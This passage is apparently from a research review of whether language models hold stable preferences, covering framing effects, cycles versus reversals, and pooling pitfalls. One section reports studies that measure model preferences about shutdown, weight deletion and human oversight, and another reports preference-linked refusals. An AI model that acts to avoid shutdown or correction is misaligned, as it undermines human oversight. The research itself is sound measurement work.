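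Some of GPT-4o-mini's changes of verdict probably came from the order of the two answers, which Yagubyan randomised on each trial, rather than from repeat noise alone. In 21 of the 29 pairs, the model chose the first answer more often than any other verdict. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average share of minority verdicts to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to variation in the provider's systems, but changes in order could also have contributed.

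Yagubyan then tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten of the pairs, collecting 20 verdicts per judge under each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, mostly ones that were already close. This is weak evidence that wording matters, because Yagubyan did not compare two sets of 20 verdicts from the same prompt, and the majorities in two such sets would differ about half the time for a truly even pair. Yorke's experiment with GPT-4.1 gives stronger evidence that a judge's instructions matter, though the largest change there was more than a rewording.

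### Which frames matter, and for which models

The evidence that framing affects a model's answers beyond noise is strongest for gains and losses. The two versions state the same odds, answers differ far less between repeats of one version than between the two versions, and the changes mostly go in one direction. The effect is well established for GPT-4o-mini and likely for the other models that Zhang and colleagues tested, though its size is most uncertain for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Changing the frame usually moved a model between giving definite advice and being uncertain, and rarely reversed its advice.

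In nearly every model family, the voting descriptions also changed answers by more than chance or paraphrasing would. The value-laden retellings did too, mainly in tests of small models. In both cases, though, the new wording gave the model some reason to answer differently. Negation had a large effect on small open-weight models and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none on Gemini 3 Flash, but a habit of disagreeing could explain much of the effect. There is no good evidence that vivid wording has any effect beyond the baseline, or that option order does in GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra.

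The effects were largest where it was most doubtful that the prompts were equivalent, so the headline figures probably overstate how often a truly neutral change of frame reverses a model's choice.

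## Why a model can pass a transitivity test and still be unstable

A model whose choices form no cycles in one frame may still choose differently in another. Three tasks are enough to show every combination of cycles within a frame and reversals between frames.

| Choices in frame 1 | Choices in frame 2 | Cycle rate in each frame | Winner reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking: program, contract, poem | The same ranking | 0% | 0% |
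| Ranking: program, contract, poem | Ranking: poem, contract, program | 0% | 100% |
| Cycle: program beats contract, contract beats poem, poem beats program | The same cycle | 100% | 0% |
| Cycle: program beats contract, contract beats poem, poem beats program | The opposite cycle | 100% | 100% |

The model in the second row passes any transitivity test in both frames, but changing the wording reverses all its choices. The model in the third row has no ranking, even though its choices in one frame perfectly predict those in the other.

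Equal cycle rates in two frames don't show that a model's preferences are stable, however many options it compares. Suppose a model chooses between every pair of options in two frames and makes the same choices in both. If we reverse every choice in the second frame, each cycle changes direction but remains a cycle, so the cycle rate stays the same even though every preference now differs between the frames.

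When both frames give a ranking, the winner reversal rate is (1 − Kendall's tau)/2, and any number of pairs can be reversed, from none to all. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking reverses only that pair and produces another ranking, so a series of swaps can reverse the whole ranking one pair at a time. With fifty items, two frames can therefore disagree about any number of pairs from 0 to 1,225, even though neither contains a cycle.

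### The link between cycles and reversals

If a model's choices in frame 1 form a ranking, cycles in frame 2 set a minimum number of reversals between the frames. *On the complexity of Slater's problems* defines the distance between a preference graph and a ranking as the number of arrows that point differently in the two. Slater's index is the distance from a graph to the nearest ranking. The number of reversals is the distance from frame 2's graph to frame 1's ranking, so it is at least frame 2's Slater index. For example, the graph of choices made by Kendall and Babington Smith's dog among six foods has an index of 2. If a model ranked six foods in one frame and made the same choices as the dog in another, at least two of the 15 pairs would have different winners in the two frames.

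A similar limit uses the cycle rate, which is easier to compute. The cycle rates in two complete graphs can differ by at most three times the winner reversal rate, just as a cycle rate is at most three times the share of arrows that point against a ranking. If 1 percent of triads are cyclic in one frame and 13 percent in the other, the winner must have reversed in at least 4 percent of pairs.

Neither limit helps when both frames have few cycles, because the minimum it gives is close to zero, while the true number of reversals could be any number. The Slater limit also never exceeds half the pairs, because if a ranking disagrees with more than half of the arrows in a graph, the opposite ranking disagrees with fewer than half.

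### No cycles, many reversals

A language model that judges texts can have a cycle rate of zero and still often reverse its verdict when the texts are swapped. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, six small models judged which of two school reading passages was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. Each model saw every selected pair in both orders. None of the 12 combinations of model and text collection had any cyclic triads, but swapping the texts changed the verdict on 16 to 78 percent of pairs.

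Some of those zeros are weak evidence of a ranking, because the paper counts a verdict that changes with the order of the options as a tie, and a triad with a tie can't be a strict cycle. Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22 percent of the reading-passage pairs. If the changes were spread independently over the pairs, only about 1 percent of triads would have a winner in all three pairs, and only those could be cycles. The most stable combinations kept 84 percent of verdicts, which would leave about 59 percent of triads that could be cycles, so finding none there is better evidence of a ranking.

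The two statistics are also separate only if ties don't count as violations. The paper reports a second kind of intransitivity, in which a model ties the first text with the second and the second with the third, but picks a winner between the first and third. This happened in 3.6 to 29.3 percent of triads. The overall rate of intransitivity correlated at 0.93 with the share of changed verdicts, so it mostly measured order effects again.

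*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) treats unstable choices and intransitive preferences as violations of different axioms. If a model picks a different option when the order of the options changes, the paper counts this as a failure of completeness, the requirement that a decision-maker be able to compare any two options. It scores transitivity separately.

Choices between pairs can also fit a ranking and still change when a third option appears, which a test that offers only two options at a time can't detect. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the models that produced almost no cycles among investment portfolios did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option shouldn't affect the choice between the others.

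### What pooling does to cycles

Researchers often average a model's answers over several frames before they look for cycles. This can create a cycle that doesn't appear in any single frame. Suppose a model ranks three tasks differently in each of three frames, as the voters do in Condorcet's paradox: program, contract, poem; contract, poem, program; and poem, program, contract. The majority then prefers program to contract, contract to poem, and poem to program, which is a cycle, although the cycle rate within each frame is zero.

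The model has a high winner reversal rate, since any two of the three frames disagree on two of the three pairs. Pooling the frames turns that disagreement into a cycle, so anyone who saw only the pooled data would mistakenly report cyclic preferences instead of frame-dependent ones.

Psychologists have the same problem when they average over people. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* uses Condorcet's paradox to warn against averaging over participants or test items that differ from each other. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences* adds that replications and larger samples can't detect or repair the resulting errors, because the averaging itself causes them. Similarly, asking a model each question a thousand times in each of the three frames would only make the pooled cycle look more certain.

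Averaging can also hide problems, as these two examples show.

| | Program beats contract | Contract beats poem | Program beats poem | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, frame 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Cycle |
| Example 1, frame 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | Opposite cycle |
| Example 1, average | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.65 | Ranking |
| Example 2, frame 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Ranking |
| Example 2, frame 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Opposite ranking |
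| Example 2, average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Ranking |

In the first example, the model has a cycle in each frame, but the cycles run in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. The average satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In the second example, every pair reverses between frames, and the average follows the frame in which the model is more decisive. The pooled ranking also depends on the share of answers from each frame, and it would reverse if fewer than a fifth came from frame 1.

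In their study of numbers, names and invented cities, Blumer and colleagues compared choices pooled across prompts with choices from single prompts. They asked the same question in 50 wordings, such as "Which of the two names do you find more appealing?" The comparison used an older dataset that covered every pair in both orders. They estimated the share of answers that contradict the best-fitting ranking, which is Slater's index expressed as a proportion.

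For names, 7 percent of the pooled majority choices contradicted the best-fitting ranking. The figure for single wordings was 10 to 28 percent, except for one wording that made the model choose alphabetically almost every time. The pooled choices therefore looked more consistent than those from almost any single wording. Much of this is probably because pooling reduces noise, since the pooled result used 50 answers to each ordered pair and each wording contributed only one. But a low pooled figure doesn't show that the wordings agreed.

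Even within one prompt, a low rate of inconsistency doesn't show that a model has a stable preference. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked which of two numbers it would "put first", 0.2 percent of its answers contradicted a ranking, compared with a third when it was asked which it would "personally fancy". But Blumer and colleagues found that it mostly answered the "put first" question by choosing the smaller number, which comes first on the number line. Over all 50 wordings it picked the larger number 70 percent of the time, so its "put first" ranking probably contradicts most of its other choices.

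Pooling can't explain every inconsistency, since Chawla and colleagues still found violations of strong transitivity with the prompt and the order fixed.

### Seven moral principles in two orders

Wasson and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that a model can be transitive and still unstable. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick between January and April 2026. They used seven principles from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into distinct concerns. The principles were physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity.

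Wasson and colleagues represented each principle with one-sentence descriptions of someone violating it. In one for physical care, a boy throws rocks at cows, and in one for loyalty, a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product. They sorted the descriptions into six blocks, from most to least severe, using ratings people had given in an earlier study. Each block has one violation of each principle, which makes 21 pairs per block, and the models judged which violation in each pair was morally worse. Five models, six blocks and two presentation orders gave 60 sets of choices.

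They tested each set for weak transitivity and for a mixture of rankings. They also applied a stricter test, which requires every pair to follow a single ranking with a probability of at least 0.9. The last column of the table counts the blocks in which a model had either the same ranking in both orders or cycles among the same principles.

| Model | Weak transitivity (of 12 sets) | 0.9 threshold (of 12) | Mixture of rankings (of 12) | Same result in both orders (of 6 blocks) |
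|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

A model can have a ranking without applying it firmly. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in nine sets, but each of those sets included at least one pair that it decided with a probability below 0.9.

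The mixture test is strict here because the researchers read exact probabilities from the models. If a model picks x over y and y over z every time, but x over z only 99 percent of the time, no mixture of rankings fits. Some of the 47 failures may therefore be too small to matter in practice. Llama 4 had one set that met the 0.9 threshold, and even that set failed the mixture test.

Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, even though the order doesn't affect the moral question.

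| Result in the two presentation orders | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The same ranking in both | 2 |
| A different ranking in each | 12 |
| A ranking in one, at least one cycle in the other | 8 |
| Cycles in both, among the same principles | 2 |
| Cycles in both, among different principles | 6 |

A test for transitivity alone would have passed 14 of these combinations in both orders, but 12 of those 14 had a different ranking in each order. Eight combinations had a ranking in only one order, and the Slater limit guarantees that at least one pair reversed in each of them. Two combinations showed the opposite result in the second block, where GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had the same cycle among authority, emotional care and loyalty whichever description came first.

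The count of 26 treats small and large changes alike. Counting the reversed pairs in the published rankings splits the 14 combinations into two groups. Nine, all from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, had between zero and three reversals among the 21 pairs. The other five, from Grok, Gemini and Llama 4, had between 17 and 20. In the fourth block, Grok went from ranking violations of physical care worst and loyalty least bad to ranking emotional care worst and sanctity least bad. Eighteen pairs reversed, which gives a tau of −0.71, even though both rankings are perfectly transitive.

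A strong position bias could cause such reversals, but then the ranking in the first order would mostly match the order of the researchers' list. In all five cases, that ranking differs from GPT-5.2's first-order ranking of the same block on at most four pairs. GPT-5.2's rankings can't come from the order of the list, because GPT-5.2 largely kept them when the order changed.

The list may have happened to follow a similar order, or the analysis may contain an error. Crediting the second-order answers to the wrong descriptions would reverse a stable ranking. The published rankings aren't enough to settle this, but Wasson and colleagues have released the underlying probabilities, so other researchers could check. Such an error wouldn't change the total of 26, because reversing every arrow leaves the same triads cyclic. The five pairs of rankings would also still differ on one to four pairs.

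### The same data after pooling

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 win probabilities for each pair of principles. The pooled choices satisfied weak transitivity and fitted a mixture of rankings for four of the five models. None met the 0.9 threshold. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical pooled rankings, and those of DeepSeek and Grok were very similar. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study. Judging by the pooled data alone, these models seem to share stable moral priorities that are fairly similar to people's.

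Gemini passed the mixture test on pooled data even though it had failed in each of its 12 sets separately. Pooling averages the win probabilities across sets, and an average tends to lie closer to one half than the probabilities that go into it. The mixture condition is easier to meet near one half. If all three win probabilities in a triad are between one third and two thirds, they can't add up to more than 2 around a cycle, so they can't violate the triangle inequality.

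Wasson and colleagues state that the pooled rankings match none of the rankings from separate sets, which is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's pooled ranking is the same as its ranking in both orders of the fourth block, so the average describes some of that model's actual choices.

Pooling had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Its pooled choices contained 11 cyclic triads out of 35, while none of its separate sets had more than five. Coin tosses would produce 8.75 on average. Its stronger preferences probably cancelled out across orders and blocks, leaving small differences with no consistent direction.

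The average also combines variation between blocks with variation from the change of order, and only the change of order is a clean test of stability. Each block has different descriptions, so a consistent judge could reasonably rank sanctity first in one block and fourth in another. People had also rated the violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty in every block, so the pooled ranking may reflect how severe the examples were rather than how important the principles are.

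### Two hundred films and four wordings

Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, studied wording instead of order. They chose 200 films: 80 acclaimed by critics but absent from a list of the biggest box-office successes, 80 box-office successes without that acclaim, and 40 with both. They asked eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, "Which of these two films do you prefer?" Every model made 20,000 comparisons in five runs, at temperature 0 and with the order of the films randomised. All eight chose the acclaimed films over the commercial ones in 66 to 88 percent of direct comparisons.

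Depending on the model, 3.8 to 12.7 percent of fully compared triads were cyclic, whereas coin tosses would have given 25 percent. Jee and Shaw also simulated choices from Bradley-Terry models fitted to each language model's answers, which gave 16.1 to 19.9 percent. The simulated rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately compared many films of similar strength. The simulation also draws each answer at random, whereas the real answers hardly varied. When a model saw the same pair ten times, an average of at least 95.9 percent of its answers matched the majority. The choices were clearly far from random, but the comparison with Bradley-Terry may make them look more coherent than they are.

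To test the effect of wording, Jee and Shaw asked the four larger models which film they "like more" and which is "closer to your taste". They fitted a ranking to 4,000 comparisons under each wording and used Spearman correlations to measure how closely the rankings agreed. The average correlation among the three wordings was between 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the model.

Those figures are close to what reruns of the same prompt produce. Two runs with identical wording had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 across the eight models, and each run used 4,000 comparisons, the same number as for each wording. If the films' scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, 12 to 18 percent of film pairs change order between two runs of the same prompt, and 15 to 17 percent change between two of the three wordings. There is little sign here that the wordings mattered, although a correlation over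 200 films could easily miss a small effect.

Jee and Shaw's fourth wording was "You are recommending a film to a general audience. Which would you recommend?" With this wording, the average correlation with the other rankings fell to between 0.26 and 0.31. By the same conversion, about 40 percent of pairs changed order, compared with 50 percent for two unrelated rankings. Noise is unlikely to explain the drop, because if the model's underlying ranking were the same under this wording, a correlation of 0.3 would require recommendation answers so noisy that two runs would correlate at only about 0.1.

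The rankings probably differ because asking what a model would recommend is a different question from asking what it prefers, not because the model is unstable. Someone can prefer *Pather Panchali*, a slow Bengali drama from 1955, and still recommend *The Godfather* to a stranger, because the recommendation depends on the stranger's taste. Jee and Shaw expected the rankings to diverge and left this wording out of their stability criterion before they ran the test. The large drop in agreement also supports the other results, because it shows that the models could respond to a relevant change in the question while mostly ignoring irrelevant ones.

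The objection to this reading is that almost any reversal can be explained away by saying the question had changed. One safeguard is to classify the frames before seeing the results, as Jee and Shaw did. Another is to repeat and paraphrase the recommendation wording. If the answers reflect a judgement about general audiences, they should be as stable across those versions as the answers about taste were. Researchers could also test whether the answers are connected with popularity, for example by checking whether they follow audience ratings more closely than the answers about preference do.

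The difference matters to users even if the models are perfectly consistent on both questions. A request such as "What should I watch tonight?" doesn't specify whether to rank films by merit or by likely appeal. As Jee and Shaw point out, the model has to infer this from context. A preference ranking from the first three wordings wouldn't reliably predict what the model recommends.

### Test, compare, then pool

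The order of the analysis determines which of these problems a researcher can find. The safest first step is to count cycles within each frame, separately for each wording and each presentation order, and compare the count with what a noisy ranking would produce. A cycle found at this stage can't result from averaging over frames.

The next step is to compare the frames with each other, using the winner reversal rate and the excess flip rate, with repeated answers as the baseline. The researcher has to decide beforehand which frames are versions of the same question, and compare only those. A request for a recommendation to a general audience is a different question, so it would be analysed separately. Reporting how many pairs reversed also helps, because reporting only whether the ranking changed would count a swap between two neighbours the same as a complete reversal.

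Pooling results across frames is the last step. If answers vary no more between frames than between repeats of the same prompt, pooling adds data and makes the ranking more precise. If they vary more than that, the average can still be useful to a developer who wants to know how a model will behave over a particular mix of prompts. But the average describes only that mix, with the weights the developer chose, and another mix could give a different ranking, so the results for each frame should appear beside it.

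In the data from Wasson and colleagues, 14 of the 30 combinations of model and block pass the first step in both orders. Only two of these, both from GPT-5.2, also pass the second step if it requires identical rankings. Nine, all from GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek, pass if it allows up to three reversals among the 21 pairs.

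## What cycles and flips show about a model's preferences

The cycle rate and the excess flip rate can each be high or low, which gives four possible combinations. The table assumes that the researcher counts cycles separately within each frame. Here, a cycle rate is high if it is well above what a model that firmly follows a ranking would produce, and an excess flip rate is high if it is clearly above zero.

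| Cycle rate | Excess flip rate | What this rules out | What it leaves open | What would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Coin tosses, and large effects of the tested frames | A preference, a factual judgement, or a rule such as alphabetical order | Items that separate these explanations, and a different method of asking |
| Low | High | Win probabilities that ignore the frame | One ranking that the model follows more firmly in some frames, or a different ranking in each | The winner reversal rate |
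| High | Low | One firm ranking, and large effects of the tested frames | Near-ties, coin tosses, several rankings drawn at random, or a real cycle | More answers per pair, then the triangle inequality |
| High | High | One firm ranking, and coin tosses in every frame | A ranking in some frames only, or no ranking in any | Tests for a single ranking and for a mixture, within each frame |

A model with a low excess may still reverse its choices between options it finds nearly equal. The first row is therefore evidence of a stable ranking only if the model's choices were also decisive.

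A model that chooses at random, with equal odds for each option, belongs in the third row because 25 percent of its triads are cyclic and the frame doesn't affect its choices. A model that returns the same cycle under every wording also belongs there. Collecting more answers per pair would distinguish the two, since the random model's win probabilities would stay near one half.

In the fourth row, a single confusing frame could cause both results, since it would produce cycles and also lead to different choices than the other frames. Capable models usually have low cycle rates, so they mostly fall in one of the first two rows.

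### When a ranking isn't a preference

Anyone who says that a model values human life above money, or who uses a fitted utility scale to predict its choices, assumes that the model's ranking stays the same in any neutral wording. But if a model picks debugging over translation in every frame, it is reasonable to make the narrower claim that it prefers debugging, even if its choices among other tasks form cycles.

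A stable ranking doesn't by itself show that a model has preferences, because a rule that ignores the merits of the options can also produce one. A model that always picked the name nearer the start of the alphabet would have no cycles and no flips. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five models rank 36 entities that could receive donations and, as a control, list them in alphabetical order. The models alphabetized the list almost perfectly, which shows that they can follow such a rule reliably, but their preference rankings were unrelated to alphabetical order.

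The prompt supplied the rule in that control, but a model can also follow a rule without being told to, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it mostly put the smaller number first. Researchers can test for this by changing a feature that shouldn't matter, for example by renaming the entities to change their alphabetical order.

Beliefs can produce a stable ranking too. A model that knows the populations of US cities will rank the cities by size perfectly without preferring any of them. Similarly, a model asked which state of the world it would prefer could answer with what it believes most people would prefer. Asking it to predict a typical person's answers would show whether that ranking differs from the one it gives as its own.

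Conversely, a cycle doesn't show that a model lacks underlying preferences. Models produce cycles even when they compare city populations, where a correct ranking exists. Chawla and colleagues found that for DeepSeek-R1 14B, 13.8 percent of the triads that included Denver violated strong transitivity, compared with an average of 5.7 percent. This suggests that the model has an unstable estimate of Denver's population, not that it has no beliefs about cities. A cycle in moral choices could also come from one item that the model interprets inconsistently, so it helps to check whether violations cluster around a few items.

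### One ranking, several or none

A model's choices could be inconsistent because they are noisy reflections of one ranking, because the model draws on several rankings, or because it has no ranking. If the cause is noise, averaging many answers recovers the ranking. If the model draws on several rankings, the average is a compromise that may match none of them. If there is no ranking, the average only describes how the model responds to a particular set of prompts.

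Sampling noise can't be the whole explanation, because Wasson and colleagues found cycles even in probabilities read directly from the models.

Chawla and colleagues favour the view that a language model has several rankings, and compare it to a "parliament of thoughts". They found that a mixture of rankings often predicted choices better than a single set of scores. But Wasson and colleagues found that only 13 of their 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Differences between the studies can reconcile these results.

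| | Chawla and colleagues | Wasson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Comparing 50 jokes, potential accident victims, cities or isotopes | Comparing violations of seven moral principles |
| Models | Seven fairly small open-weight models | Five widely used models, mostly commercial |
| Data | Sampled answers, pooled over four prompts and both orders | Exact probabilities from one prompt, with each order separate |
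| Reasoning before the answer | Yes, in models trained to reason | No |
| Criterion | Better predictions than a single set of scores | An exact match with some mixture of rankings |

The difference in criteria probably matters most. Chawla and colleagues tested which of two approximations predicts better, and a mixture can predict better even if both are wrong. Every model they fitted is a mixture of rankings, because even the coin-toss part is equivalent to following a ranking half the time and its reverse the other half. Their best fit would therefore satisfy the triangle inequality even if the real choices did not. Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture could be exactly right, and a discrepancy of one percentage point can be enough to fail that test.

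Pooling choices across prompts also makes them more likely to fit a mixture, so the pooled choices that Chawla and colleagues analysed might fit one even if the choices under each prompt did not.

A fairer comparison would measure how far each set of win probabilities is from the nearest mixture of rankings, separately for each prompt and order, in both datasets. Mixtures would be a good approximation if most sets were off by a percentage point or two, but not if they were off by ten.

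The moral study also suggests that the prompt may determine the ranking. A model with a mixture of rankings can switch between them when it answers the same prompt twice, but here the ranking usually switched when the order of the descriptions changed. Psychologists use the term "constructed preferences" for preferences that people form in response to a question instead of retrieving them from memory. That description seems to fit these models better than noise around one fixed ranking. It is still unclear whether the remaining inconsistency comes from several rankings or none.

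### Changing the whole method

An instrument is a complete method of eliciting preferences, such as forced choice, pricing or a trade-off game. Changing the instrument is a more drastic test than rewording a question, and published results suggest that it affects how coherent a model's preferences appear. Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices and found that large models had coherent preferences, whereas Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a game in *Beyond Mimicry* and found very little coherence.

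In the game, a model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise points and a warning that picking 3 will bring a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, with an intensity between 0 and 10. A model that prefers to avoid the penalty should stop picking 3 at some point as the intensity rises. One version instead offers free time as a reward for picking 2. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models on six kinds of penalty or reward, with 50 answers at each intensity. Of the 48 combinations, they classified five (10.4 percent) as coherent trade-offs and 26 (54.2 percent) as showing no trade-off.

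A model that shows no trade-off may still have a preference. For example, a model that always picks 3 might put the instruction to maximise points above everything else. The two studies also used different models, outcomes and instruments, so we cannot tell which difference caused the disagreement.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models the same and changed only the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, criticism, repetitive work and memory across conversations. Hung presented them to eight models with five instruments:

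- a forced choice between two outcomes
- the points game with a numerical scale of intensity
- the points game with a verbal scale
- a question about how much of one outcome is worth a given amount of another
- a request that the model predict its own forthcoming choice.

Each combination had five repeats, and the design took 11,400 calls in total. The instruments produce scores in different units, so Hung standardised the scores for each model and instrument, then split their variance by source.

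| Source of variance | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between outcomes shared by all models and instruments | 17.9% |
| Differences between models that hold across instruments | 2.7% |
| Differences between instruments that hold across models | 29.7% |
| Differences specific to one model with one instrument | 18.6% |
| Variation between repeats | 31.1% |

Only two of these sources of variance distinguish one model's ranking from another's: the 2.7 percent that holds across instruments and the 18.6 percent that doesn't. Using unrounded figures, 87.6 percent of this model-specific variance depended on the instrument. Chance alone would make some of it appear to depend on the instrument, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect. In these simulations, the instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8 percent and reached at most 44.2 percent. In the real data, the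 share stayed between 77.7 and 93.4 percent when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that the verbal scale couldn't grade by intensity.

Hung also calculated a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how well a model's distinctive ranking would reproduce with a new set of instruments and repeats. It runs from 0 to 1:

0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348

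The numerator is the variance between models that holds across instruments. The denominator is that variance plus the instrument-specific variance, divided by the five instruments, and the variance between repeats, divided by the 25 answers. The coefficient is 0.051 with one instrument and one answer, and 0.348 with all five instruments and 25 answers. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.8, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

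This coefficient measures whether models differ from one another in a stable way. It doesn't measure whether one model has a stable ranking. If every model had exactly the same preferences, the coefficient would be zero, however stable those preferences were. The five models in this analysis did largely agree, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. If we count the part of the ranking that they share as well, the same method gives:

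(0.1883 + 0.0279) / (0.1883 + 0.0279 + (0.3124 + 0.1963)/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65

So a single model's overall ranking carries over to new instruments better than you would expect from the figure of 0.348. But the instrument still accounts for about 70 percent of the variance in a model's scores when variation between repeats is left out, compared with 87.6 percent in Hung's narrower measure.

The disagreement is mostly between different kinds of instrument. Averaged over models, forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two versions of the points game correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numerical game and −0.29 with the verbal one. This may be because the game partly measures how strictly a model follows the instruction to maximise points, in which case the disagreement would reflect the game more than the model's preferences. The negative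 correlation may also be an error, since Hung had to write new wording for the favourable outcomes on the verbal scale and couldn't completely rule out that the scale was reversed.

The analysis required a score for every combination, which excluded three of the eight models: Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, a version of Llama with different later training. Claude refused 18.4 percent of the questions and gave an exchange rate of exactly zero whenever its answer could be scored. Hermes reached the length limit in almost a third of its responses. The 87.6 percent figure therefore describes only five models. The exclusions could also bias it, because a model may refuse to trade off the same outcomes it would otherwise answer most firmly about.

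Differences between models were measured much more reliably for some outcomes than for others. The reliability coefficient was 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. It was zero for deletion of weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory across conversations. The coefficient would be zero if all five models had equally strong preferences about an outcome, so these zeros don't show that the models were indifferent.

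The results matter for decisions about model welfare. Anthropic has committed to interviewing its models before retiring them and publishing their answers. Hung argues that such answers will depend on the questions as well as on the model, so a report of a preference should name the method used to elicit it.

### Choosing and pricing

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's preferences can reverse between choosing and pricing. People often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. Suppose one gamble offers a 90 percent chance of $10 and the other a 10 percent chance of $90. Someone might choose the first but demand $8 to sell it and $12 to sell the second. A common explanation is that setting a price draws attention to the size of the prize.

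Language models make the same reversal. When Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro chose between such gambles and priced them in separate conversations, they chose one gamble but priced the other higher 48 percent of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 31 percent at the highest. Noise explains some of this, but in about four fifths of the reversals the model chose the safer gamble and priced the riskier one higher, as people tend to.

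This report's two statistics, cycles and flips, may not detect when a model's prices rank gambles differently from its choices. Prices can't form a cycle, because each gamble has its own number and numbers can always be ranked. The choices may not form a cycle either, and both rankings may stay the same when the researcher rewords the questions.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared pricing with direct comparison for flights, apartments and hotels. They gave six models a description of a customer, so their results concern the models' judgements about someone else's preferences. For pricing, the models estimated the most the customer would pay for a single item. For direct comparison, they estimated how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another. If the answers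 came from one set of dollar values, the two methods would agree on average.

Depending on the model, the two methods gave amounts that differed by more than sampling error would explain in 42 to 88 percent of the 48 comparisons, but they clearly favoured different offers in only 2 to 12.5 percent. Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same to the customer whatever they buy, which may not hold for large purchases such as a year's rent.

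Dollar values can also be inconsistent without any reversal. Suppose a model values the program at $10 more than the contract and the contract at $10 more than the poem, but the program at only $5 more than the poem. Its answers consistently rank the program first, the contract second and the poem third, but no set of prices fits all three differences. Ford and colleagues tested this by comparing direct estimates with the sum of smaller steps. The direct estimate and the sum differed by more than sampling error in 6 percent of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.8.

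### Do measured preferences predict behaviour?

A ranking is better evidence of a preference if it also predicts what the model does in other situations. Slama and colleagues tested for this by ranking 72 entities from models' pairwise choices, then giving the same models other tasks involving those entities.

The rankings closely predicted donation advice. When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the model's advice correlated with its preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 entities, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. But choosing where someone should donate is very similar to choosing which entity one prefers, so these results may mostly show that the ranking is stable across related questions.

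Refusals are a more independent test. All five models refused more often to give donation advice involving entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83.

Preferences had little or no effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular entity. Two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be more accurate for entities it preferred less, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point between the most and least preferred entities. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on longer tasks involving web searches or computer security, but they tested only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful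 may outweigh the models' preferences when they are working for a user.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models for the probability that a patient had an illness, and separately asked them to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers used these answers to estimate how heavily each model weighted a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. For example, if a model diagnoses an illness despite giving it a low probability, it must be weighting a missed illness much more heavily than a false alarm.

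The estimated costs matched 61 to 82 percent of each model's decisions, while the costs the models stated themselves matched only 24 to 60 percent. Part of this gap arises because the researchers fitted the estimated costs to the same decisions they used to score them. Still, the models' stated priorities were a poor guide to their choices.

The estimated costs also changed with the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own probability estimate to the question, the model deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly. That estimate came from the same model and patient record, so the change looks more like a framing effect than a response to new evidence.

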